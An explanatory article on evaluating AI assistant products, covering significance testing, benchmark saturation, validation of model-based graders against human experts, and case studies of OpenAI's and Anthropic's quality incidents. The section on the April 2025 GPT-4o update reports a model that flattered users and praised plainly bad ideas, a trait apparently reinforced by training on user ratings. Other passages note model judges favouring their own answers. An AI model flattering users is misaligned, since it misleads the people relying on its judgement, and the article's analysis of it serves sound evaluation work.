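If the team requires a larger fall before it raises an alarm, it misses about half of the harmful changes. Collecting more conversations avoids this but adds work to every check. Running a second test when needed takes much less work, since only 26 changes in 100 need one, but it misses one or two more harmful changes than the original check.

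*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) tested an automatic release check by planting faults in a system that handled tickets and running each version on 60 tickets from each of two datasets. Removing key safety rules reduced the share of outputs that complied with policy by more than 90 points, a drop that any sensible check would catch. But the check also failed a version whose scores had shifted by only one or two points, when a single ticket out of 60 is worth 1.7 points. That result was correct because the version had a planted fault, but a check that sensitive would probably stop many harmless changes too.

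### When no difference can show

An evaluation can also fail by giving good and bad versions the same score. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Allen Institute for AI, looks at developers who train small models to decide how to build a large one. It defines signal as the gap between the highest and lowest scores of comparable models, and noise as the variation in one model's score over the last stages of its training, each divided by the average score. Neither measure alone was much use for predicting whether a benchmark would rank large models in the same order as small ones, but the ratio of signal to noise explained about 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how well the two rankings agreed.

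A larger test wasn't always better. On MMLU, an exam that covers many academic subjects, the 16 subjects with the highest ratios predicted the order of larger models better than the whole exam did. Mistakes in the questions may be part of the reason. Earlier research had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 subjects, and ten of those were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. If the shop's refund scores are noisy, it should be careful about dropping refund conversations from its test and should add more of them instead, because customers will keep asking for refunds.

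When every good model gets nearly full marks on a benchmark, differences in their scores no longer show which model is better. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest possible score. They use "stagnation" for cases where the top models are indistinguishable at a low score, which better models may overcome. They found saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated, and keeping the test questions private made little difference.

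"Nearly half" is a rough figure because it depends on a debatable way of calculating margins of error. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, the researchers treated each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions. If the top five models on a 400-question test score between 93% and 95%, saturation on the study's scale from 0 to 1 is 0.93 (very high) with this adjustment and 0.24 (low) without it. When the researchers varied the adjustment, the benchmarks stayed in roughly the same order, but fewer than a quarter remained in the same category.

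Product teams can run into the same limit. If the shop's assistant fails only five of the 200 conversations, no new prompt can produce a significant improvement on a single run. Even if a prompt fixed all five and broke nothing, five coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review company that was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests asked for code in a single attempt and missed the model's gains on longer, more complex tasks, so the company built new tests.

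A saturated test is still useful for detecting a decline, since a fall from 195 passes to 180 would be a clear warning. Anthropic recommends moving tasks that the assistant has mastered into a regression suite, a set of tests that should nearly always pass, and finding harder tasks to measure improvement.

### Setting the threshold from costs

A product team can weigh the loss from a missed regression, M, against the loss from a needless delay, D, instead of using the 95% standard for every decision. If P is the chance that a change is harmful, the team should hold the change back when P × M is greater than (1 − P) × D. If a missed regression is ten times as bad as a delay, the team should hold back any change with more than a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of being harmful. If the two are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%.

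The original alarm check produced 8 real alarms for every 18 false ones. Holding back every flagged change is therefore worthwhile only if a missed regression does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a delay (18/8). With 4.5 false alarms for every 8 real ones, that threshold falls to 0.56.

If the team had no idea beforehand how large a difference to expect, the new prompt's gain of 3 ± 4.6 points means there is about a 10% chance that it is worse than the old one. If a regression and a delay would do equal harm, the team should adopt the new prompt, even though the gain isn't statistically significant. If a regression would do ten times as much harm as a delay, 10% is just above the cut-off, and the team should test more conversations first. If most earlier rewrites made hardly any difference, the chance that this one is worse is higher than 10%.

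When the stakes are high, the same rule can require a very large number of tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who treats an unsafe release as a hundred times as bad as a needless delay and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. The regulator would need at least 915 tests with no failures if the harm rate is one in 100, and at least 92,097 if it is one in 10,000.

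Adopting a useless change can have a cost too. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) compared rules for deciding when to end a test on users. When adopting a useless change cost nothing, the best rule was to stop as soon as the expected loss from a wrong choice was small. Once the cost reached about 2% of the average size of a real effect, a stricter rule did better. Swapping one prompt for another costs the shop almost nothing, but a second model that checks every reply adds bills and maintenance work, so the team should ask for clearer evidence before adding it.

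If the team mainly wants to avoid harm, it can decide the largest fall it could accept and check whether the interval rules out anything worse. The new prompt's interval goes down to −1.6 points. A team that could accept a two-point fall can adopt the prompt, but it would need more conversations if its limit were one point.

The team should write down these costs and limits before it runs the test, while nobody knows which rule would favour their own prompt. It should also set separate limits for failures that differ greatly in severity. The eight conversations that fail only with the new prompt count equally in the pass rate, but the shop might reasonably hold back that prompt if even one sent a refund to the wrong customer.

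## How is an automated grader checked against human judgement?

Those margins of error are calculated as if every mark were correct. A model judge will pass some bad conversations and fail some good ones, and running it on more conversations won't remove those mistakes. A team needs a person to mark some of the same conversations to find out how often the mistakes happen.

The online shop needs a judge only for questions that ordinary code can't settle, such as whether the assistant explained its decision clearly enough for the customer to know what happens next.

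### From one expert's labels to a tested judge

*AI Evals* and Husain's earlier guide, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, recommend similar procedures. Combined, they run as follows:

1. Choose the person whose judgement counts.
2. Have that person mark conversations as pass or fail and write a reason for each mark.
3. Split the marked conversations into three parts: 10–20% as examples to put in the judge's instructions, 40–45% for development, and the rest for a final test.
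4. Write the instructions, run the judge on the development part, read the disagreements, revise, and repeat.
5. Run the finished judge once on the test part. Record what share of the good conversations it passes and what share of the bad ones it fails.
6. Mark fresh conversations and measure again when the product, its customers or the judge's model changes.

The first step is to choose a human judge, and developers often appoint themselves or their manager, which Husain calls "a recipe for disaster". For a support chatbot, he would choose the director of customer service. That person's written reasons should be detailed enough for a new employee to follow. In one of the guide's examples, an assistant cancels a flight as requested without checking that the customer is sure. The conversation gets a pass, with a note about the missing check. A company that has paid for a few accidental cancellations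 might well fail it, but a model judge can't apply a rule requiring confirmation unless someone writes it down.

The team splits the labels because each revision fits the judge a little more closely to the development conversations. If the judge does much worse on the test part, the team has probably overfitted it and needs a new test set after the next round of changes.

*AI Evals* suggests 100 to 200 labels for each kind of failure, with 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures in each of the development and test parts. If 15% of the shop's conversations fail, the expert would have to read about 400 random ones to find 60 failures. It is quicker to search where failures are likely, for example among complaints and very long chats. But failures that are easy to find may also be easy for the judge to detect, so the test could make the judge look better than it is.

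Honeycomb used an automated judge to grade database queries. The judge's instructions described the query language, gave guidelines, and included example queries, each with a verdict and critique from the company's expert, Phillip Carter. After three rounds of revision, the judge agreed with Carter over 90% of the time. Husain reports that adding such critiques often raises agreement between judge and expert by 15–20%.

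### Standards that change during grading

The procedure assumes that the expert knows what a good answer is before marking any. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and colleagues, 2024) found that people partly work this out while marking. The researchers built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, writes several possible checks for each one (as code or instructions for a judge), and keeps the checks that best match the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. Nine practitioners who had built language-model products tried it while thinking aloud. Each had up to 40 minutes to create checks for a model that picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets.

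Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. The researchers call this criteria drift. Two of the five had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were. Another participant had ruled out hashtags and then had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike". One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output just to be consistent with earlier grades. When asked whether the finished checks matched their grades, the nine gave scores from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

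Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to this particular model's outputs. A single short session on someone else's task can't establish that more time wouldn't have helped. A person who has run a support desk for ten years probably starts with firmer standards. Still, even Honeycomb's expert said that reading the judge's reasoning made him realise he "wasn't being consistent" about some edge cases.

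Criteria drift can improve the standard, when an expert notices something that matters to customers, or lower it to whatever the model can manage. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns could be either. Whenever a rule changes, the expert should write down why and mark the earlier conversations again, including those in the test set. Otherwise the team will be measuring the judge against two different standards.

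Human involvement helped EvalGen choose what to check in descriptions of 100 Amazon products. Four checks based on criteria a person had approved caught 73% of the bad outputs, while nine checks from a fully automatic system caught 49%. Both sets also wrongly rejected 39% of the good outputs. On summaries of medical calls, the two systems did equally well, but each caught only a third of the bad outputs.

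*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week study of a team going through this process. Three developers at an American university were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. One of the researchers joined the team and observed it for about 71 hours. The developers first drafted criteria from online advice, but found them too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid teaching experts, who edited the criteria and compared the judge's marks with their own opinions of the chatbot's answers.

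The experts found disagreements and tried to fix them by clarifying the wording and adjusting the scales. But they couldn't rerun the judge during the workshop to see whether an edit had helped, so they made only minor changes. Some also had trouble keeping the task in mind. One said it took a while to work out that the judge was evaluating the chatbot while the experts were evaluating the criteria.

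The team then planned to have experts rate chatbot conversations and to compare their ratings with the judge's. The experts had to read each conversation in full, decide which criteria applied, and justify every rating, which proved too tedious. The developers took over the rating because they believed the workshops had taught them how an expert would mark, so the team was now partly checking the judge against developers' guesses about what experts would say. The developers adjusted the judge's instructions until its rankings were closer to the experts' and their own.

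The developers also looked for criteria that separated their chatbot from a standard GPT model, and tended to set aside a criterion if most of its scores were perfect. This is reasonable for choosing between two models, but near-perfect scores may mean that the judge is too lenient rather than that the chatbots are good, and only an expert's marks could settle which. The study describes a team that wanted expert judgement but ended up with less of it than planned, mainly because rating conversations was slow and dull. Because it covers only one small academic team, it can't show how common such shortcuts are.

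### Pass or fail, or marks out of five

Husain's two guides and *AI Evals* argue for pass-or-fail labels. On a numeric scale, people disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, they pick the middle to avoid a decision, and someone eventually has to choose a cut-off anyway. The written reason that accompanies a pass-or-fail label can still record that an answer was correct but too long.

*AI Evals* adds that scales need larger samples to show a difference, but this is true only if people use the scale inconsistently. If their marks were reliable, a scale would usually need fewer conversations, because a pass-or-fail label doesn't record the difference between a narrow pass and a clear one. The case for pass or fail therefore depends on how people use scales in practice. On this, the guides draw on long experience with clients but don't compare teams that used each method.

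*AI Evals* suggests tracking gradual improvement with several separate yes-or-no checks, such as whether each of five expected facts appears in an answer. A team can then report the share of conversations that pass every check. This makes each judge's job easier, but each added check is another chance to wrongly fail a good conversation. If five judges each wrongly fail 5% of good conversations, independently of one another, about 23% of good conversations will fail at least one check (1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23).

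Pass or fail is the better start for the shop because its team needs to know which conversations to fix, and they can't tell that from a 3 for clarity.

### Why high agreement can mean little

Suppose the shop's expert marks 100 conversations and passes 85. A judge that passes everything agrees with the expert 85% of the time, though it would never find a single fault. A second judge gives these results:

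| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 81 | 4 | 85 |
| Expert fails | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

This judge agrees with the expert 91% of the time (81 + 10), only six points more than the useless one. Cohen's kappa makes the difference clearer by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

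Expected agreement is how often the two graders would agree if they kept their own pass rates but marked at random. For the judge that passes everything, it is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85, so kappa is zero. For the second judge, it is 0.85 × 0.86 + 0.15 × 0.14 = 0.752, so kappa is (0.91 − 0.752) / (1 − 0.752) ≈ 0.64. Honeycomb's figure of over 90% is also a raw agreement rate, so how meaningful it is depends on how many of the queries Carter had passed.

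Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common failures are. If only 2% of conversations were bad and the second judge made mistakes at the same rates as before, its agreement would rise to 95% but its kappa would fall to 0.32. It is safer to report separately how often the judge passes good conversations, here 81 of 85 (95%), and how often it fails bad ones, here 10 of 15 (67%). Youden's J is the sum of these two rates minus one, or 0.62 for this judge. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes everything.

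*AI Evals* calls an error a "positive", so its true positive rate is the share of bad conversations that the judge catches. Statistical papers on model judges often call a correct answer the positive case, which swaps the true positive and true negative rates. A team can avoid confusion by saying in plain words what each rate measures.

### Correcting the pass rate

A team that knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake can correct the score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts for this a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical screening tests.

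Let θ be the true pass rate, q₁ the share of good conversations that the judge passes, and q₀ the share of bad ones that it fails. The judge's passes consist of good conversations that it passes correctly and bad ones that it passes by mistake, so the judged pass rate p is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If the shop's judge marks 200 new conversations and passes 160 of them, or 80%, then with q₁ = 0.953 and q₀ = 0.667, the true pass rate is about 0.467 / 0.620, or 75%. The judge's score is too high because it passes a third of the bad conversations. For an assistant with a true pass rate above about 88%, the score would be too low, because the judge would wrongly fail more good conversations than it wrongly passed bad ones.

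The 75% is uncertain because the 67% is based on only 15 known failures. The 95% Wilson interval for 10 out of 15 runs from 42% to 85%, and putting those two values into the formula gives true pass rates of 59% and 81%. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend also allows for chance in the 200 conversations and the 85 known passes, and runs from 58% to 87%.

More known failures would help most. With 100 of them and the same catch rate, the range would narrow from 59–81% to 71–78%. If the expert can mark only 100 conversations, Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the work suggests about 40 failures and 60 passes for this judge.

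Even with known error rates, a judge may give a less precise estimate of the pass rate than the expert alone. If the shop's expert marked 100 of the new conversations, the standard error of the pass rate would be about 4.3 points. The corrected judge, calibrated on the original 85 passes and 15 failures, has a standard error of 5.6 points even if it marks an unlimited number of conversations. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time to improve on human labels alone, and one that is right 90% of the time does so only if the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

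The main reason to build a judge is therefore to reuse the expert's labels. The expert marks one set of conversations, and the judge can mark conversations from every later version of the assistant within minutes. But correcting for the judge's errors works on later versions only if its error rates stay the same.

### When the judge treats two versions differently

Even if the error rates stay the same, the judge will understate the difference between two versions. The judged difference equals the true difference multiplied by J, so the shop's judge would score a real gain of three points as 1.9 points.

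If the judge's error rates change between prompts, the worse prompt can score higher. Suppose the old prompt has a true pass rate of 80% and the new one 77%, but the new prompt's warmer tone causes the judge to miss more bad conversations, so that it now fails only 40% of them. The judged pass rate rises from about 83% to 87%. Correcting both scores with the old error rates increases the apparent rise from four points to seven, although the true pass rate fell by three.

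*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this kind of reversal in real data. Two judges marked the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw marks put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting the marks with the same error rates for both models widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points. All the 95% intervals excluded zero, so the wrong ranking looked statistically reliable. Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's, with a J of 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma against 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen.

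PPI++, the most dependable method in Fiedler's tests, needs human labels for each model. It starts from the pass rate in a model's human-marked answers and adjusts it by how much the judge's pass rate differs between those answers and the rest. The adjustment shrinks as the judge gets worse, so a useless judge barely changes the human result. In biology, PPI++ picked the right model but overstated its lead, with estimates of 14.9 and 13.7 points.

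These judges were weak in biology, and Fiedler chose the subject to contrast with a less problematic one, so reversals this large may be rare. But in mathematics, where the two models were almost tied and the warning signs were mild, the raw marks still put Gemma about four points behind. The shop should therefore have the expert mark some conversations from the new prompt before believing a small gain.

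Fiedler asks anyone who reports a judge's scores to disclose whether the scores are corrected, how many human labels the correction used, whether the labelled outputs came from the same model, and how accurate the judge was for each model. They should also state which sources of chance their intervals include. The shop could report its 80% in one sentence, saying that the judge passed 160 of 200 conversations, the corrected rate is 75% (58–87%), and the judge caught 10 of 15 known failures.

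### Biases a team can test for

An automated judge's ratings can depend on things unrelated to quality. Husain lists the order of the options and small changes in the formatting of the judge's instructions. The length and style of the answers can matter too. Accuracy also varies widely between judges. Fiedler cites 2025 work by Tan and colleagues in which it ranged from near chance to about 80%.

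A judge may reward answers that only superficially resemble good ones. AI Engineer's summary of a 2025 conference talk describes a product-search system whose relevance checks gave reassuring results before launch. Users then complained, because the checks had emphasised matching keywords and missed whether the product was what the person had asked for. The same talk describes a judge that began giving inconsistent marks to identical cases after its model changed. A team can avoid this by fixing the version of the judge's model and checking the judge again before moving to a new version.

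A model judge can give consistent verdicts and still be inaccurate. *AeroEval* (2026) describes a system that uses a model judge, among other checks, to assess AI-planned drone flights. The judge assessed 15 flights three times each and gave the same verdict every time on 14 of them. But it accepted three of the 12 flights that experts had rejected, a false-accept rate of 25%. With so few flights, the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 53%. The researchers concluded that this judge can't provide safety assurance on its own, and they combine it with fixed rules and human intervention.

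Models can also favour their own answers, but *AI Evals* says it is usually fine for the same model to run the product and judge it, provided the judge answers a narrow yes-or-no question and agrees well with human labels. That is reasonable when the shop compares two prompts for one model. It is riskier when the shop chooses between two companies' models and one of those companies also supplies the judge, because any favouritism would then help only that company's model.

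The shop can look for several of these biases without collecting new labels. It can swap the order of two replies, add a polite but empty paragraph, or change the formatting, and count how often the verdict changes. It can also insert a known error, such as a wrong refund date, into good replies. These tests reveal only the biases that somebody thought of, so the expert still has to mark a random sample from time to time. Eugene Yan makes the same point about live products in his blog post *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*, where he argues that automated judges extend a team's habit of reading outputs but can't replace it.

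### One expert or several

*AI Evals* advises most small and medium-sized companies to let one expert, whom it calls a "benevolent dictator", decide how conversations are marked. This avoids long arguments and gives the automated judge one standard to follow. A company that works in several fields or cultures may need more people. They should mark the same conversations separately, use kappa to measure their agreement, and then discuss which part of the instructions caused each difference. After adding a rule or example to the instructions, they mark the affected conversations again. If they still disagree, one expert decides and records the reason.

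Using a single expert makes the labels more consistent but doesn't show whether another competent person would agree with them. The head of customer service, for example, may care more about tone than customers do. The shop would do well to have a second person mark 50 of the conversations, even if the expert has the final say. The expert could also mark 30 old conversations again without seeing the earlier marks. If the two sets of marks match only 90% of the time, the shop shouldn't expect an automated grader to agree with the expert 98% of the time.

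Errors in the expert's labels also count against the judge. Suppose there are 85 good and 15 bad conversations, and the expert mistakenly fails four of the good ones. A perfect judge would fail only 15 of the 19 conversations labelled as bad, so it would appear to miss about a fifth of the failures.

Experts can make frequent mistakes on difficult material. *Tampered ML* (2026) introduced flaws into copies of designs for machine-learning experiments. People with graduate-level training compared each original with its flawed copy, without knowing which was which. They preferred the original in 123 of 210 cases (59%) and the flawed copy in 73, and found the rest unclear. This first comparison was mainly meant to engage them with the designs before they learned where the flaw was, so it probably understates what careful reviewers can do. But if a team had used those first choices as the correct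 answers, it would have marked an automated grader wrong for spotting many of the real flaws.

### When the experts disagree

Teams often combine several raters' labels into one, for instance by majority vote, then compare the judge's agreement with that label to the raters' agreement with one another. This can make the judge look better than it is. Suppose three raters and a judge are each right 80% of the time, independently. Any two raters agree on 68% of answers, but the judge agrees with the majority on 74%, because the majority is right more often than any one rater. The judge seems to beat the humans although it is only as accurate as each of them. A fairer test would compare the judge with a fourth human, scored against the same majority. If that person were also right 80% of the time, they would score 74% too.

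*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) tested leading models, and methods that combine several automated judges, on three benchmarks that included summaries of computer code. It separated the answers on which human raters agreed from those on which they didn't. Where the raters disagreed, comparing judges with the raters' combined label often made the judges appear to match or surpass people. An overall agreement rate can therefore hide poor performance on difficult cases, which are often where a team most wants help.

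Sometimes more than one label is defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares ways of collecting raters' opinions in such cases. The judge that looks best when raters must choose a single answer can be among the worst when they may give every answer they consider correct, because people and models settle ambiguous cases differently when forced to choose. Pass-or-fail labels have this problem. The shop could reduce it by letting its expert mark a conversation as "could go either way" and reporting the judge's results on those conversations separately.

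The correction formula doesn't solve this problem, because Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a fixed way of settling disagreements, and treat the result as the truth. If the experts would disagree about a tenth of the shop's conversations, the interval of 58–87% doesn't account for that uncertainty.

What the team should do depends on why its experts disagree. If the instructions are vague or a reviewer couldn't see the order history, the team can fix that and ask for new marks. Other disagreements are about values, like those among the mental-health experts from different clinical schools.

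At the shop, one manager might fail any refusal that doesn't include an apology, while another thinks an apology wrongly admits fault. Suppose a new prompt apologises more, and its pass rate rises from 80% to 88% by the first manager's standard but falls from 78% to 70% by the second's. The average of the two would not change. The team should report both managers' results, ask whoever is responsible for customer service to choose a standard, and only then check the judge against it.

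## What should a team do when evaluations and people disagree?

Even when a model judge agrees with the shop's expert about single conversations, its results can't settle every dispute over a launch. The new prompt may pass 87% of the tests while a support agent who has tried it for an afternoon still feels that something is wrong. The team should first check whether any of its tests would have detected what bothers the agent. If none would, the 87% pass rate isn't evidence against the complaint, even if its margin of error is small.

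OpenAI and Anthropic have described three such disagreements in unusual detail. Both companies wrote their accounts afterward, and OpenAI staff gave reporters a different account of one important point.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. It then A/B tested these on some users. A version known internally as HH did best, because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

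Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did a vibe check on HH. A member told the reporters that the team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss this sycophancy. But OpenAI said that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. The accounts therefore differ on how specific the warning was that the company overruled.

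The A/B results behind that decision were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training as a new signal, and later concluded that this had probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B test counted the same kind of ratings. If flattery earns a thumbs-up, training on the ratings makes a model more flattering, and a test that counts them favors the more flattering model. A good result in that test was therefore little reason to dismiss a tester's concern that the model was trying too hard to please.

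OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, but it could have developed one. Anthropic had done so in 2022, and OpenAI's own researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25. Users complained at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

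The rollback restored a version from late March, known as GG, which chief executive Sam Altman also considered too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A test that only compared HH with GG would have understated the problem, because GG already flattered people too much. A fixed standard, such as the share of plainly bad ideas that a model praises, would be safer.

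Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned a trial phase for users who opt in to give early feedback. It also promised to block launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. Commenting on OpenAI's account, Willison says the biggest mistake was letting test results outweigh the vibe checks. People inside the company apparently concluded mainly that it urgently needed a test for sycophancy. The test will probably last longer as a fix than the promise, because a manager under pressure to increase usage can dismiss a tester's unease more easily than a failed test. By October 2025 the head of ChatGPT was circulating a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

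### Three bugs in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in the computer systems that run its Claude models. Customers were the ones who noticed them.

| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Known reach | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | August 5 | Some ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long ones | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour | September 4–16, with one outside platform still to come |
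| Corrupted output | August 25 | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some English replies, and obvious syntax errors in some code | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
| Compiler bug | August 25–26 | The system sometimes dropped the most likely next token | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4–12 |

Users began to report worse answers in early August. Anthropic couldn't tell these reports from the usual variation in feedback, and only opened an investigation late in the month, when the reports had become frequent and persistent. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply the same day, but nobody immediately connected them to the change.

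In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison found it notable that Anthropic had confirmed Opus 4.1 was worse for 56.5 hours, because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded.

Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a release to a small group. Its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It also hadn't run them continuously on the systems that customers used, so a test could easily have bypassed the faulty routing.

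An average can also hide a fault that is severe for a few people. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's next requests were likely to go there too. Suppose that 1,000 people use Claude equally and eight of them have all their requests misrouted. Even if all those requests failed, the overall pass rate would fall by at most 0.8 points, too little for most tests to detect. The eight would be right that Claude had become much worse, even though the other 992 had seen no change.

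Engineers also had trouble reproducing the faults. The compiler bug came and went depending on which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. So if a team can't reproduce a complaint, that is weak evidence against it.

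Anthropic responded with evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and added a test for unexpected characters. It also promised continuous quality checks on its live systems and better tools for tracing user reports without sacrificing privacy.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

About seven months later, Anthropic had to explain another decline. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes it to three changes in the software around the models.

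On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. Internal evaluations had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits at medium effort, and Anthropic decided that the loss was worth accepting. Users disagreed, and the company restored the high setting on April 7. Most people had kept the medium default in the meantime, but that does not necessarily mean they were satisfied with it, because people often leave a default alone without having chosen it.

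On March 26 Anthropic released a change that was meant to save time and computing costs but contained a bug. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once. Instead it cleared it on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test, and Anthropic's own staff had used it without catching the bug. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause, and they fixed the bug on April 10.

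On April 16 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. But when engineers investigating the complaints removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They removed the line on April 20. It was added too late to explain any of the complaints from March, but without those complaints Anthropic might not have found the problem so soon.

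The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD. According to VentureBeat's *Is Anthropic nerfing Claude* (2026), Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, and argued that since February Claude had been reasoning less, stopping too early and editing code before studying it. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, pointed out in an online reply (bcherny, 2026) that a display change had removed Claude's reasoning from the stored files, which probably distorted the analysis. Cherny also called medium effort a "sweet spot" for most users.

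Cherny's explanation was partly right, since the lower default was one of the causes. But the bug that erased Claude's reasoning was still active. One user replied that Claude had become much more inclined to rush a job "even on high effort", which a change to the default could not explain. Cherny then asked for the identification numbers of bad sessions, to see whether there was a fault or the results were "within variance", and another user posted several. This was a good request, but it would have been better to make it before offering an explanation.

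Some of the public evidence that Claude had gotten worse was poor. On April 12 BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark for false statements by AI models, announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened it. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, noticed that the earlier result came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the six tasks in both tests, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%. The head of the security firm TrustedSec reported that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. None of these figures came from a controlled comparison of Claude Code before and after a change.

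InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) says Laurenzo's symptoms closely match the three causes, though Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim. The decline in Laurenzo's data began in February, before any of the three changes. A user can be right that a product got worse but wrong about when or why, so a team should investigate the symptom even if it rejects the explanation.

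Anthropic was slow to recognise the problem, and this hurt its relationship with customers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that some cancelled their subscriptions and felt misled by early replies that implied nothing was wrong. Anthropic denied being less than open. It now wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers get, and it plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever the standing instructions change. It will gradually release any change that might make Claude less capable.

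### Testers before a launch, users after it

OpenAI had a few experienced testers, each of whom had spent a long time with the new model. While the old version was still in use, a manager could have asked them which answers seemed wrong, and a few days' delay would have done little harm. Anthropic had to interpret reports from a large, self-selected group of customers who used different settings and ran into different faults.

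It also had to do so amid steady complaints. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November 2024 that complaints about models getting dumber were "constant" at every company, although for the most part the models were not changing. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he suggests that small changes in wording can produce quite different answers, and that people notice a model's limits once the excitement wears off. A week before Anthropic confirmed the faults in Claude Code, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentioned this loss of excitement, known as habituation, as a possible explanation for users' complaints.

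A team can often check whether habituation explains the complaints. Habituation should make complaints grow gradually, mostly among people who have used the product for a long time. A fault is more likely to make them jump after a particular change, including among newcomers. The jump in complaints on August 29, 2025 looked like a fault. The misrouting of 0.8% of requests in early August would have been much harder to recognise this way.

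### The complaints that came to nothing

The doubters were at least partly right in all three incidents, but that is why the companies wrote about them. Nobody publishes an account when a tester feels uneasy and the launch goes well.

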